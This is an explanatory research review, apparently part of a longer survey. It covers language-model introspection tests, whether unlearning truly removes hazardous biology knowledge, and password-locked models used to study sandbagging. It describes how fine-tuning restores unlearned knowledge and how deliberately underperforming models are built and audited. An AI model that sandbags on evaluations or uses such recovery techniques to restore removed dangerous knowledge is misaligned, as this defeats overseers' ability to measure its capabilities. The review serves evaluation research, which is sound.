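The second group, the *gates*, is in later layers and pushes the model towards answering no. Gates are most active when no concept is inserted. The most important one also responds to ordinary text that leads up to an emphatic "no". When a concept is inserted, the evidence carriers reduce the gates' activity, which allows the model to answer yes.

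The team tested this by resetting up to 200 gates in insertion trials to their values from control trials. This reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from insertion trials into control trials made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers made the main gate about twice as active, but cutting detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting about 441,000 of them.

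The main gate responded much more weakly to insertions in the base model than in the released one. The gate still worked after the team disabled the refusal direction, so refusal training must suppress detection in some other way. The team concludes that post-training created the gating mechanism, as it apparently created a new refusal mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B.

This conclusion is plausible but not certain. The transcoders came from the released model, and the team also applied them to the base model, where they may miss features that work differently. In a test without transcoders, one layer stood out in the released model and none did in the base model. But the base model wasn't detecting anything, so there were no successful detections to trace to a layer. How preference training would produce such gates is also unknown.

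### Asking the base model a different question

Base models do much better when the question doesn't call for a yes or no. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed the Olmo 3 32B base model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. When they introduced the disturbance after the first of 64 layers, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A disturbance that early may work much like a change to the words themselves. When they introduced it six layers later, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

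A probe could identify the disturbed sentence far earlier in training than the model could. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. Information about the disturbance therefore spreads through the network without any learning, but the model has to learn how to use it in an answer.

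Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, ran both kinds of test on Olmo 3.1 32B. They disturbed the model's activations on a sentence by either setting some to zero at random or adding random noise. When given two sentences, the base model could tell almost perfectly which one had disturbed activations, as long as the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two possible answers. When given one sentence and asked whether its activations had been disturbed, the same model did no better than chance.

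After SFT, Olmo said yes more often as the disturbance got stronger. DPO then made it say yes less often at every strength, and reinforcement learning lowered the rate slightly further. The final version rarely reports a disturbance, although it can correctly pick which of two sentences was disturbed over 95% of the time. DPO also made it say no more often to questions it had no way of answering, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. So the model had become more reluctant to say yes in general, not just about its internal states. This may be why disabling the refusal direction has so little effect on Olmo.

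In terms of signal detection theory, DPO raised the model's criterion, the amount of evidence required for it to answer yes, without lowering its sensitivity. Suppose the evidence is a score with a standard deviation of 1 that averages 0 without a disturbance and 1 with one. A model that answers yes to any score above 0 detects 84% of disturbances but has a false positive rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the detection rate to 16% and the false positive rate to 2%. The model is equally sensitive at both thresholds, but someone who looked only at the detection rate would think it had lost most of its ability.

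In Olmo, the same training stage, DPO, seems to have had both effects. It removed the false positives that had made the model's reports of inserted concepts worthless, but it also kept the model from reporting disturbances it could locate.

### Revealing or teaching?

Macar and colleagues got the largest improvement in Gemma by training a single vector and adding it to the model's activity at one layer in every trial. They trained the vector on 8,000 examples with 400 concepts and tested it on 100 other concepts. The detection rate rose by 75 percentage points, with no false positives, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 55 points.

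The team sees this as evidence that the released model had far more ability than it showed. The vector is the same in every trial, so it can't contain information about whether there was an insertion, and the rest of the network has to detect that. Adding the vector also helped when the insertion came at a later layer than the vector.

However, the examples taught the model exactly how to answer this kind of question. The vector's 5,376 numbers, at 16 bits each, take up about 400 times as much space as the 26-byte update that improved Qwen's mathematics, so there was much more room for learning something new.

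Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, exclude fine-tuned models from their tests for a similar reason: training may give a model a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that even small models can learn to locate disturbances when trained on examples based on their own activations. Prompting and disabling the refusal direction give the model no worked examples of the task, so gains from these methods are better evidence of a hidden ability than gains from direct training.

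### What are the models detecting?

A model that says it detects a thought about bread may only have detected that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither gave any false positives in control trials. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of insertions but correctly named at most 14% of the concepts. When it named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time.

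They also found that insertions can make a model say yes to absurd questions. At one of the layers where Qwen did best, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It was still more likely to report an injected thought than to make this claim, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Some apparent detections in such experiments are probably false claims caused by the insertion itself.

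Singh and colleagues tried to separate insertions from other unusual situations. In some trials they inserted nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, in which Lindsey's result had been reproduced, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulation through the prompt" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell it apart from an injected thought.

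These results weaken the claim that models can inspect their own internal states. They are less of a problem for comparing stages of training, since training can also develop or hide a general sense that something is wrong. But they make it more important to check that a higher detection rate isn't just a greater tendency to say yes. The 7.3% false positive rate for the version of Gemma without its refusal direction measures how often it says yes when nothing has been inserted, not how often an insertion would make it say yes to an absurd question.

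The setting is also artificial because, as Lindsey points out, models never encounter inserted concepts in training or normal use. Results from this test may therefore not carry over to more practical abilities. A tester can check coding ability by running the code a model writes, but here the main evidence is the model's yes or no, so the results are unusually sensitive to anything in training that changes its default answer.

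## Does training a model to forget remove the knowledge?

Preference training reduced Olmo's reports of disturbances that it could still locate, apparently as a side effect. In unlearning, developers deliberately train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data, the text of a copyrighted book or facts that could help someone build a weapon, while keeping everything else. Pretraining a new model without the unwanted text would be the most reliable method, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request.

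Researchers use the word "unlearning" for more than one goal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should mean only making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of documents. Many papers instead measure whether the model fails questions about a topic. A model that refused to discuss the topic would pass that test, even if it had lost none of its knowledge.

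### Raising the loss or scrambling the activations

One family of methods reverses ordinary training. Pretraining lowers a model's loss on a text, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each one. A method called gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted text and keeps it low on other text, by minimising

−(loss on unwanted text) + α × (loss on text to keep)

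α controls how strongly training protects the rest of the model's knowledge. Since p can get ever closer to zero, the loss on the unwanted text can grow without limit, so training can easily ruin the model's writing. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits this damage by comparing the model with its original version. But a model can do well on either objective and still encode a fact, as long as it gives a low probability to the sentences that state it.

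Other methods, such as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scramble the network's internal activity. RMU trains the network so that, at one chosen layer, text on the unwanted topic produces activations close to a random vector, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information about the topic, and the model's answers on it become guesses. Here too, the facts may survive in parts of the network that training barely changed.

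### Eight methods on one model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct forget biology that could be misused. They tested the result on WMDP-Bio, which has four options per question and uses fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of change to the model's weights or activations. The table gives the best result of each type and a score for longer written answers, which they used to measure fluency.

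| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Best prompt-based test | Best change to weights or activations | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting, which also scrambles activations | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Four other methods | 0.24–0.32 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.71–0.78 |
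| TAR, designed to resist fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Random guessing scores 0.25, so unlearning seemed to work. The best prompts raised scores to no more than 0.39, so a tester who could only write prompts would probably have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Changing the weights or activations brought seven of the eight models back to between 0.57 and 0.71. Fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

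TAR was the exception, but the model it produced could barely write. Its resistance to fine-tuning may therefore result from general damage, and doesn't show that a usable model can resist in the same way. *DETER* (2026) also cites evidence that tamper-resistant methods can be much less durable under stronger fine-tuning than their developers had reported.

Test-taking tricks can raise WMDP-Bio scores. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right. Part of the recovery could therefore come from models relearning how to spot a likely answer, though 0.57 to 0.71 is well above what this trick alone can achieve. The low scores after unlearning also look odd, because a model that had never learned the biology but was good at multiple-choice tests might score well above chance (0.25).

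### Retraining on one set of facts and testing on another

As with any recovery through fine-tuning, the models may have learned the facts again from the new training data. Che and colleagues fine-tuned them partly on biology papers from the WMDP collection, which may contain some of the answers. So few examples could hardly cover the whole test, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery came from knowledge the models already had.

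Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to answer this objection. They made a model unlearn a large set of facts, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another. Learning when one event took place, for instance, doesn't help a model work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If retraining on some facts brings back others, those others must still have been in the weights.

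Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. One set of facts contained the dates of 20th-century events, and another was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. A third grouped the subjects of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so that the groups had little in common. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, limiting the strength of each method so that it reduced performance on other knowledge by no more than 5%.

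They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but a model that only guessed would score 25% and have a rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model would still have recovered about 81% of the knowledge.

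Retraining might have taught the model a trick for the WMDP questions, such as choosing the longest option. But that trick is useless for dates, where every option is a year, and retraining restored those too. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still restored most of the dates.

The control used randomly generated birthdays for invented people. When a model that had never seen any of these birthdays was trained on some of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest. So the retraining itself taught the model very little about the facts in the test.

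The birthdays also produced the best result for unlearning. Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by fine-tuning, then made it unlearn them. After RMU, retraining again recovered a large share of them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is little better than guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays only superficially, which would fit the "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found in small models. Whatever the reason, researchers who teach a model invented facts and then remove them may overestimate how well the same method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

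Retraining can also fail to reveal knowledge that is still there. Deeb and Roger tested whether it would recover birthdays they had deliberately hidden in a network. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then froze those layers and trained only the second half to forget some people's birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, and retraining soon brought it back to 83%. But retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

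### Why forgotten facts come back

Unlearning may suppress the usual way of stating a fact more than the fact itself. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested an unlearned model by asking it for the name of an invented author. The model rarely produced the kind of sentence that would contain the answer, but when given the start of that sentence, it completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmless text with similar sentences could therefore bring the names back, even if the text contained none of them.

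How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on the format of the question. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports that after one unlearning method, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 11% of open-ended questions about a topic correctly but 44% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The model could still pick out many answers that it no longer produced.

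Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, varied the reasoning that a question requires. To test whether a model has unlearned that someone was a citizen of France, for example, they might ask on which continent that person held citizenship. They tested six methods on three models with up to 32 billion weights, and measured the share of the original accuracy that each method removed. The results varied widely, and indirect questions didn't always reveal more remaining knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU removed 22% of the accuracy on direct questions and 88% on questions about what several people have in common. Gradient ascent (gradient difference without the protective term) removed 72% on direct questions but 33% on questions that the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. Testing with a single type of question can therefore make a method look much more or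 less effective than it is.

### Models that never learned the facts

If unlearning leaves most knowledge in the weights, models that never had the knowledge should respond differently to fine-tuning than models trained to forget it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded.

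Filtering did not noticeably affect the models' general abilities. On a version of WMDP-Bio in which the models rated each answer without seeing the others, filtered models performed at chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

The filtered models provide a comparison that Che and colleagues lacked. If a few steps on biology papers were enough to teach the facts, the filtered models should have learned them quickly too. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different base models, but O'Brien and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, fine-tuning their own models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic. Representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, soon stopped suppressing the knowledge, while the filtered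 models' scores did not change. The articles could not have taught the biology, so the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how filtering training data works in models of different sizes, using medicine as a harmless example. Removing whole documents is imprecise because a model can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated text. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, either hiding them from the model or leaving them in the text without training the model to predict them.

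Filtering had a greater effect in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size tested, a model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computing power. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

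A model whose training data has been filtered can still use information that it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Representation rerouting prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked in more kinds of test than either did alone. But no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant passage.

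Ten thousand steps is also not many for someone determined to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, but they did not test this. Their models were also weak by current standards. They trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so it had less knowledge to lose than a leading model would.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis.

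### Checking the tests against known cases

Several tests of a network's internals are meant to show whether knowledge is suppressed or absent without a long series of attempts to recover it. Most researchers have used these tests without checking them on models where they already know the answer. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked them on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

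Kaleem invented 156 people, taught the models the birth cities of 108 of them, and chose 48 of those 108 to be forgotten. One comparison model had never learned about the 48. Others were trained to forget the 48 while their lower layers were frozen. Those layers remained identical to the ones in the model that knew the cities, so they still encoded whatever they had encoded before.

A good test should tell these two kinds of model apart. Kaleem gave each forgotten person a score in each model, and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen score from one model would be higher than one from the other. A value of 0.5 means that the test can't distinguish the models, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The models' answers were nearly useless, with values of 0.51 to 0.58, even when Kaleem reworded the questions. Three internal tests did better, with values of 0.65 to 1.00:

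- *Probes* tried to read the birth city from the model's activations.
- *The logit lens* converted the activations of middle layers into probabilities for each city.
- *Relearning* used the same idea as Deeb and Roger's design. Kaleem retrained the model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much it improved on the other half.

When Kaleem applied these tests to ordinary unlearning methods, the tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen, the probes did no better on the RMU model than on a model that had never learned the cities, and only slightly better on the NPO models. Yet the RMU and NPO models all relearned the cities faster than the never-taught model. The evidence was strong for RMU (0.82) but weaker for NPO (0.58 to 0.61).

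The disagreement is possible because a probe detects only information that is present in the activations in a simple form. Knowledge can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations this way, and a little training may bring it back. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also found no trace of the knowledge in models treated with RMU or NPO, and classifies these methods as erasure because prompts did not recover it. But Deeb and Roger cite hand-written jailbreaks that did recover information from RMU models, and their own results show that retraining can too. Finding nothing with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

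Kaleem's most reliable sign of unlearning was that the models gave the right answer too low a probability. A model that was never taught about a person should not rate that person's real birth city as especially unlikely. In GPT-2, the never-taught model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9, while two NPO models gave it −33 and −36. A difference of 24 is a factor of about 26 billion. Much of this drop was general damage, since NPO also made the right answer less likely for people the models had never learned about. The additional drop for the forgotten people was 8 to 10, or a factor of roughly 3,000 to 22,000.

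Every unlearned model showed this sign, and detecting it requires only the probabilities of answers, not access to the network's internals. However, a tester needs a similar model that never learned the facts, which outsiders will rarely have. The sign also shows only that someone tried to remove the knowledge, not whether the knowledge remains, because a model could in principle avoid an answer too strongly and also have lost the underlying fact. Kaleem used fine-tuning to teach the models invented facts, so the results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

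### Geometry and restoration

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect knowledge without trying to recover it. They recorded a model's activations for a question, such as one about Harry Potter, and subtracted its activations for the same question with the names replaced. The difference should mainly reflect what the model associates with the names. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

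In all ten models tested, the differences were much more scattered for questions about invented authors than for questions about Harry Potter. The result is promising, but the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the models know the answers. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the other questions concern several unrelated people, which may partly explain the greater scatter.

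The measure predicted less well whether unlearned knowledge would come back. Across about 45 combinations of model, subject and unlearning method, its correlations with successful recovery had a magnitude of only around 0.5, and their sign depended on the recovery method. Researchers recovered less knowledge from models with more scattered differences when they put examples in the prompt, but more when they steered the models' activations. Testers therefore can't treat scatter as a general sign that knowledge is gone. The measure is more useful for exposing obvious suppression. In Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent eliminated all overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, but left the geometry almost unchanged.

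Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested whether unlearning had only suppressed a model's knowledge. They used image classifiers, not language models. After a classifier had unlearned a category such as birds, they identified internal features that had represented birds in the original network, and pushed those features in the unlearned network strongly towards their original values. With two of the twelve unlearning methods, accuracy on bird pictures was 0% after unlearning and 100% after this restoration.

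Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppressed the category, but their control makes this less certain. For the control, they took the pretrained network from before it had learned the task and trained it without any bird pictures. After restoration, its accuracy on birds also rose from 0% to between 96% and 100%. They attribute this to the general knowledge of images the network gained in pretraining, which may well have included birds. However, the restoration procedure also brings in information about each picture from the original network. A successful restoration therefore shows that the later layers can still use that information. It doesn't show whether the unlearned network had kept it.

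Only the method that reset and retrained some of the network's layers stayed at 0% throughout. Even this result is ambiguous, because the retrained layers may be unable to use the old features.

### Edits that resist relearning

Some recent methods seem to go beyond shallow suppression. Suslik and colleagues argue that earlier methods overlooked a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. The embedding of "Hogwarts", for example, may already link it to magic and schools. Their method, EMBER, finds patterns shared by the embeddings of tokens related to a topic and subtracts those patterns from the embeddings. It changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each topic.

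Tests of the unlearning method EMBER covered 18 topics, from Harry Potter to the Second World War. Combined with edits to deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, EMBER reduced the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions to 29%. Fine-tuning the model on a few paragraphs about the topic raised accuracy only to 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. The model could still write fluently, unlike the one that TAR produced.

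This is the strongest of these results for unlearning, but it has two possible explanations. The edits may have removed much of the knowledge, or they may have made text about the topic harder to learn from, because the model no longer processes the key words properly. Giving the same paragraphs to a model pretrained without the topic would help distinguish these explanations. If that model also reached only about 35%, the edited model would be behaving much like one that had never learned the facts.

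## Can fine-tuning recover an ability that was hidden on purpose?

A tester who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement can't tell whether the ability is missing or the fine-tuning failed to bring it out. An improvement is hard to interpret too, because nobody knows how well an ordinary model could do at its best. A method that recovers half of an ability may look like one that recovers all of it. Researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about to measure how well a method works.

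Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' abilities behind a password. A *password-locked model* gives good answers if the prompt contains the password and poor answers otherwise. Testers treat its score with the password as the ceiling and try to reach it without the password. Researchers also use locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag, meaning they underperform on purpose.

### Building the lock

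To lock a model, the team fine-tuned it on strong answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a decoy, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that extra text alone wouldn't unlock the model.

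| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining a mistake in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

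For the first three tasks, the team got the strong answers from another copy of the same base model, trained for the task, so the locked model was able to learn to give such answers. The team used separate sets of problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so a model couldn't score well by memorising test answers.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated hundreds of times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of repetitions that gave the best score on the test problems, so the results look slightly better than a tester could expect in practice. Still, one solution can't teach a model to program, so the improvement is what we would expect if fine-tuning recovered an ability the model already had.

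Recovering the hidden ability on MMLU took a few hundred examples. MMLU answers are single letters, which carry at most two bits of information each on average and don't show whether a competent model chose them. A worked solution carries more information and is harder to memorise.

Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others. The team fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as algebra or law, and tested them on the remaining areas. In mathematics, the models did as well as if the demonstrations had covered every area. On MMLU, the results depended more on which area the demonstrations came from. Demonstrations in mathematics also unlocked programming, and vice versa. Training on one area often unlocked others even when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. The demonstrations seem to have taught the models to give their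 best answers in general, and little about any particular subject.

### Poor demonstrations and rewards

Results were worse when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, and more demonstrations didn't help. They probably outperformed it because they couldn't fully imitate its errors. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. A low score after such training is weak evidence that the newer model lacks the ability.

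When the team trained the locked model on the reference demonstrations, its code explanations stayed well below the ceiling, however many demonstrations the team used. The locked model had originally learned this task from a strong model's answers. That strong model had first imitated the reference explanations and then gone through several rounds of preference training, which made it better than imitation alone could. The reference explanations were therefore worse than what the locked model could already write. When the team used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. Demonstrations therefore have to be as good as the hidden ability, and in a style the model can imitate.

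Testers who can't write good demonstrations may still recognise good answers. For this case, the team used reinforcement learning without the password. In one method, expert iteration, they had the model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. In another, they used preference training on pairs of the model's own answers. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which hardly ever solved a problem.

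As with reasoning, reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. In an extreme case, the team trained models to produce random tokens without the password, and reinforcement learning found no good answers to reinforce. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped. This didn't restore the full ability, but the models then succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them further.

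### Locks that are harder to open

Later researchers made hidden abilities harder to recover and compared more methods of recovering them. The main comparison is *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which added representation rerouting to some password-locked models to scramble their internal activity whenever the password was missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results: prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for programming, and steering the models' activations failed.

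Le and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning test on eleven newly locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using school-level science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the scores with and without the password, so the original result holds for considerably larger models. However, these locks may have been unusually easy to open. The largest model scored 98 percentage points lower without the password, so it was almost never right. Guessing would have got about a quarter of the questions right, so the model must still have been identifying the correct answers to avoid them, which a model that imitates a weaker one doesn't have to do.

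The same experiments suggest why steering had failed. For each layer, the team found the direction v, scaled to length 1, that separates a model's average activations with and without the password. They then replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

where h·v measures how far h lies along v, and t is its average value when the password is present. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, this value was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the team had moved it about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting it to zero recovered only 26% of the gap, while setting it to the unlocked value recovered nearly all of it. A push that is too small can therefore make it look as if there is nothing to recover.

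This method, which the team calls grafting, matched fine-tuning on all eleven models. But the team needed the password to measure t, and a tester who had the password could just use it. A version fitted without the password recovered only about 28%. Fine-tuning is more practical because it needs only good answers.

Representation rerouting made recovery much harder. When Le and colleagues added it to a small locked model, neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap. The model still did almost as well as before when given the password, so the ability was still there. A tester without the password could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that it was missing.

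Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can get past this kind of lock, at least in some models. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. They also tried their own method, which trains adjustments to a small share of the attention heads, choosing those whose connections with related heads weaken most when the model is locked. The table shows accuracy on questions where guessing would score about 25%.

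| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruct model | With rerouting, base model | With rerouting, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

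Fine-tuning worked well on the base model with rerouting but poorly on both models with only a password lock, where five examples in the prompt worked far better. The number of demonstrations may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier results. Most of the fine-tuning experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations. If these did too, we would expect poor recovery from multiple-choice answers, since MMLU had needed several hundred.

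Repeated runs also gave very different results. After full fine-tuning, the password-locked base model scored 28% on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a single run could easily have scored much higher or lower. No method was best on all four models, so testers should try several methods and keep the highest score.

Measured recovery also depends on how the model is tested. When Le and colleagues applied grafting to a released model with rerouting, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap if they looked only at which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and only 35% of the gap was recovered in coherent answers. The second figure is more relevant for a skill that requires long answers, such as planning an experiment.

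### A test with 70-billion-weight models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations. One team prepared five models, two of which were locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A second team had to find the locked models without knowing how the first had made them. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. With fine-tuning allowed, it classified only two correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try every task.

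Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of each task, written by a stronger Claude model, restored full performance in both locked models. Prompting was unreliable. One locked model improved less with different prompts than some unlocked models did.

Training on a different task gave mixed results. The first locked model underperformed on many tasks, and one demonstration of a difficult science question also raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 percentage points. The second underperformed only on hacking challenges, and demonstrations of other tasks hardly improved its score on them. One likely reason is that the model was already doing its best on those other tasks, so the training didn't teach it to stop underperforming. The broad transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found may therefore depend on demonstrating at least one locked task. Testers can't safely rely on demonstrations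 of a harmless skill to reveal a dangerous one.

Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, much as a developer might to make a helpful-only model. Refusals almost disappeared, but the locked abilities did not return, and scores on most tasks fell. Some earlier studies had recovered abilities this way, often with training data closer to the test. A model that never refuses can still have an ability that is hidden for some other reason.

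Some of the unlocked models also improved after one demonstration, which makes the results harder to interpret. One gained 10 points on the science questions, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Many models learned to win or draw at noughts and crosses almost every time, but the opponent always played the same way, so they only had to copy the moves in the demonstration.

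A locked model can score higher than it does with the password. The password raised the second locked model's score on hacking challenges by only 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35. At least some of the difference must come from something other than unlocking the model. The demonstration may have taught the model a useful approach, or brought out an ability that the original Llama model didn't show either. A recovery rate of 100% therefore means only that fine-tuning did as well as the password.

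If a model that nobody has deliberately locked improves sharply after one demonstration, that doesn't show that anything was holding the ability back. This matters less for safety tests, because if one example makes a model much better at hacking, the higher score is the better guide to what others could do with it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on the tasks being tested, whether or not anyone suspects that they are hiding abilities.

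### Are artificial locks too shallow?

A short round of fine-tuning creates a password lock by teaching the model a simple rule: answer badly if the password is missing. The lock may be like the "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found in small models, which left the original skill almost intact. Ordinary training could hide an ability in more complicated ways, which a few demonstrations might not undo.

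Some evidence suggests that the locks are superficial. In two of their four tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved the locked model, even though those answers were no better than the ones it already gave. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that some locks don't properly distinguish the right password from a wrong one. Its method takes the internal activity that a password produces and inserts it into a locked model. Activity from a wrong password restored the ability as fully as activity from the right one, and the first few tokens of the password restored part of it.

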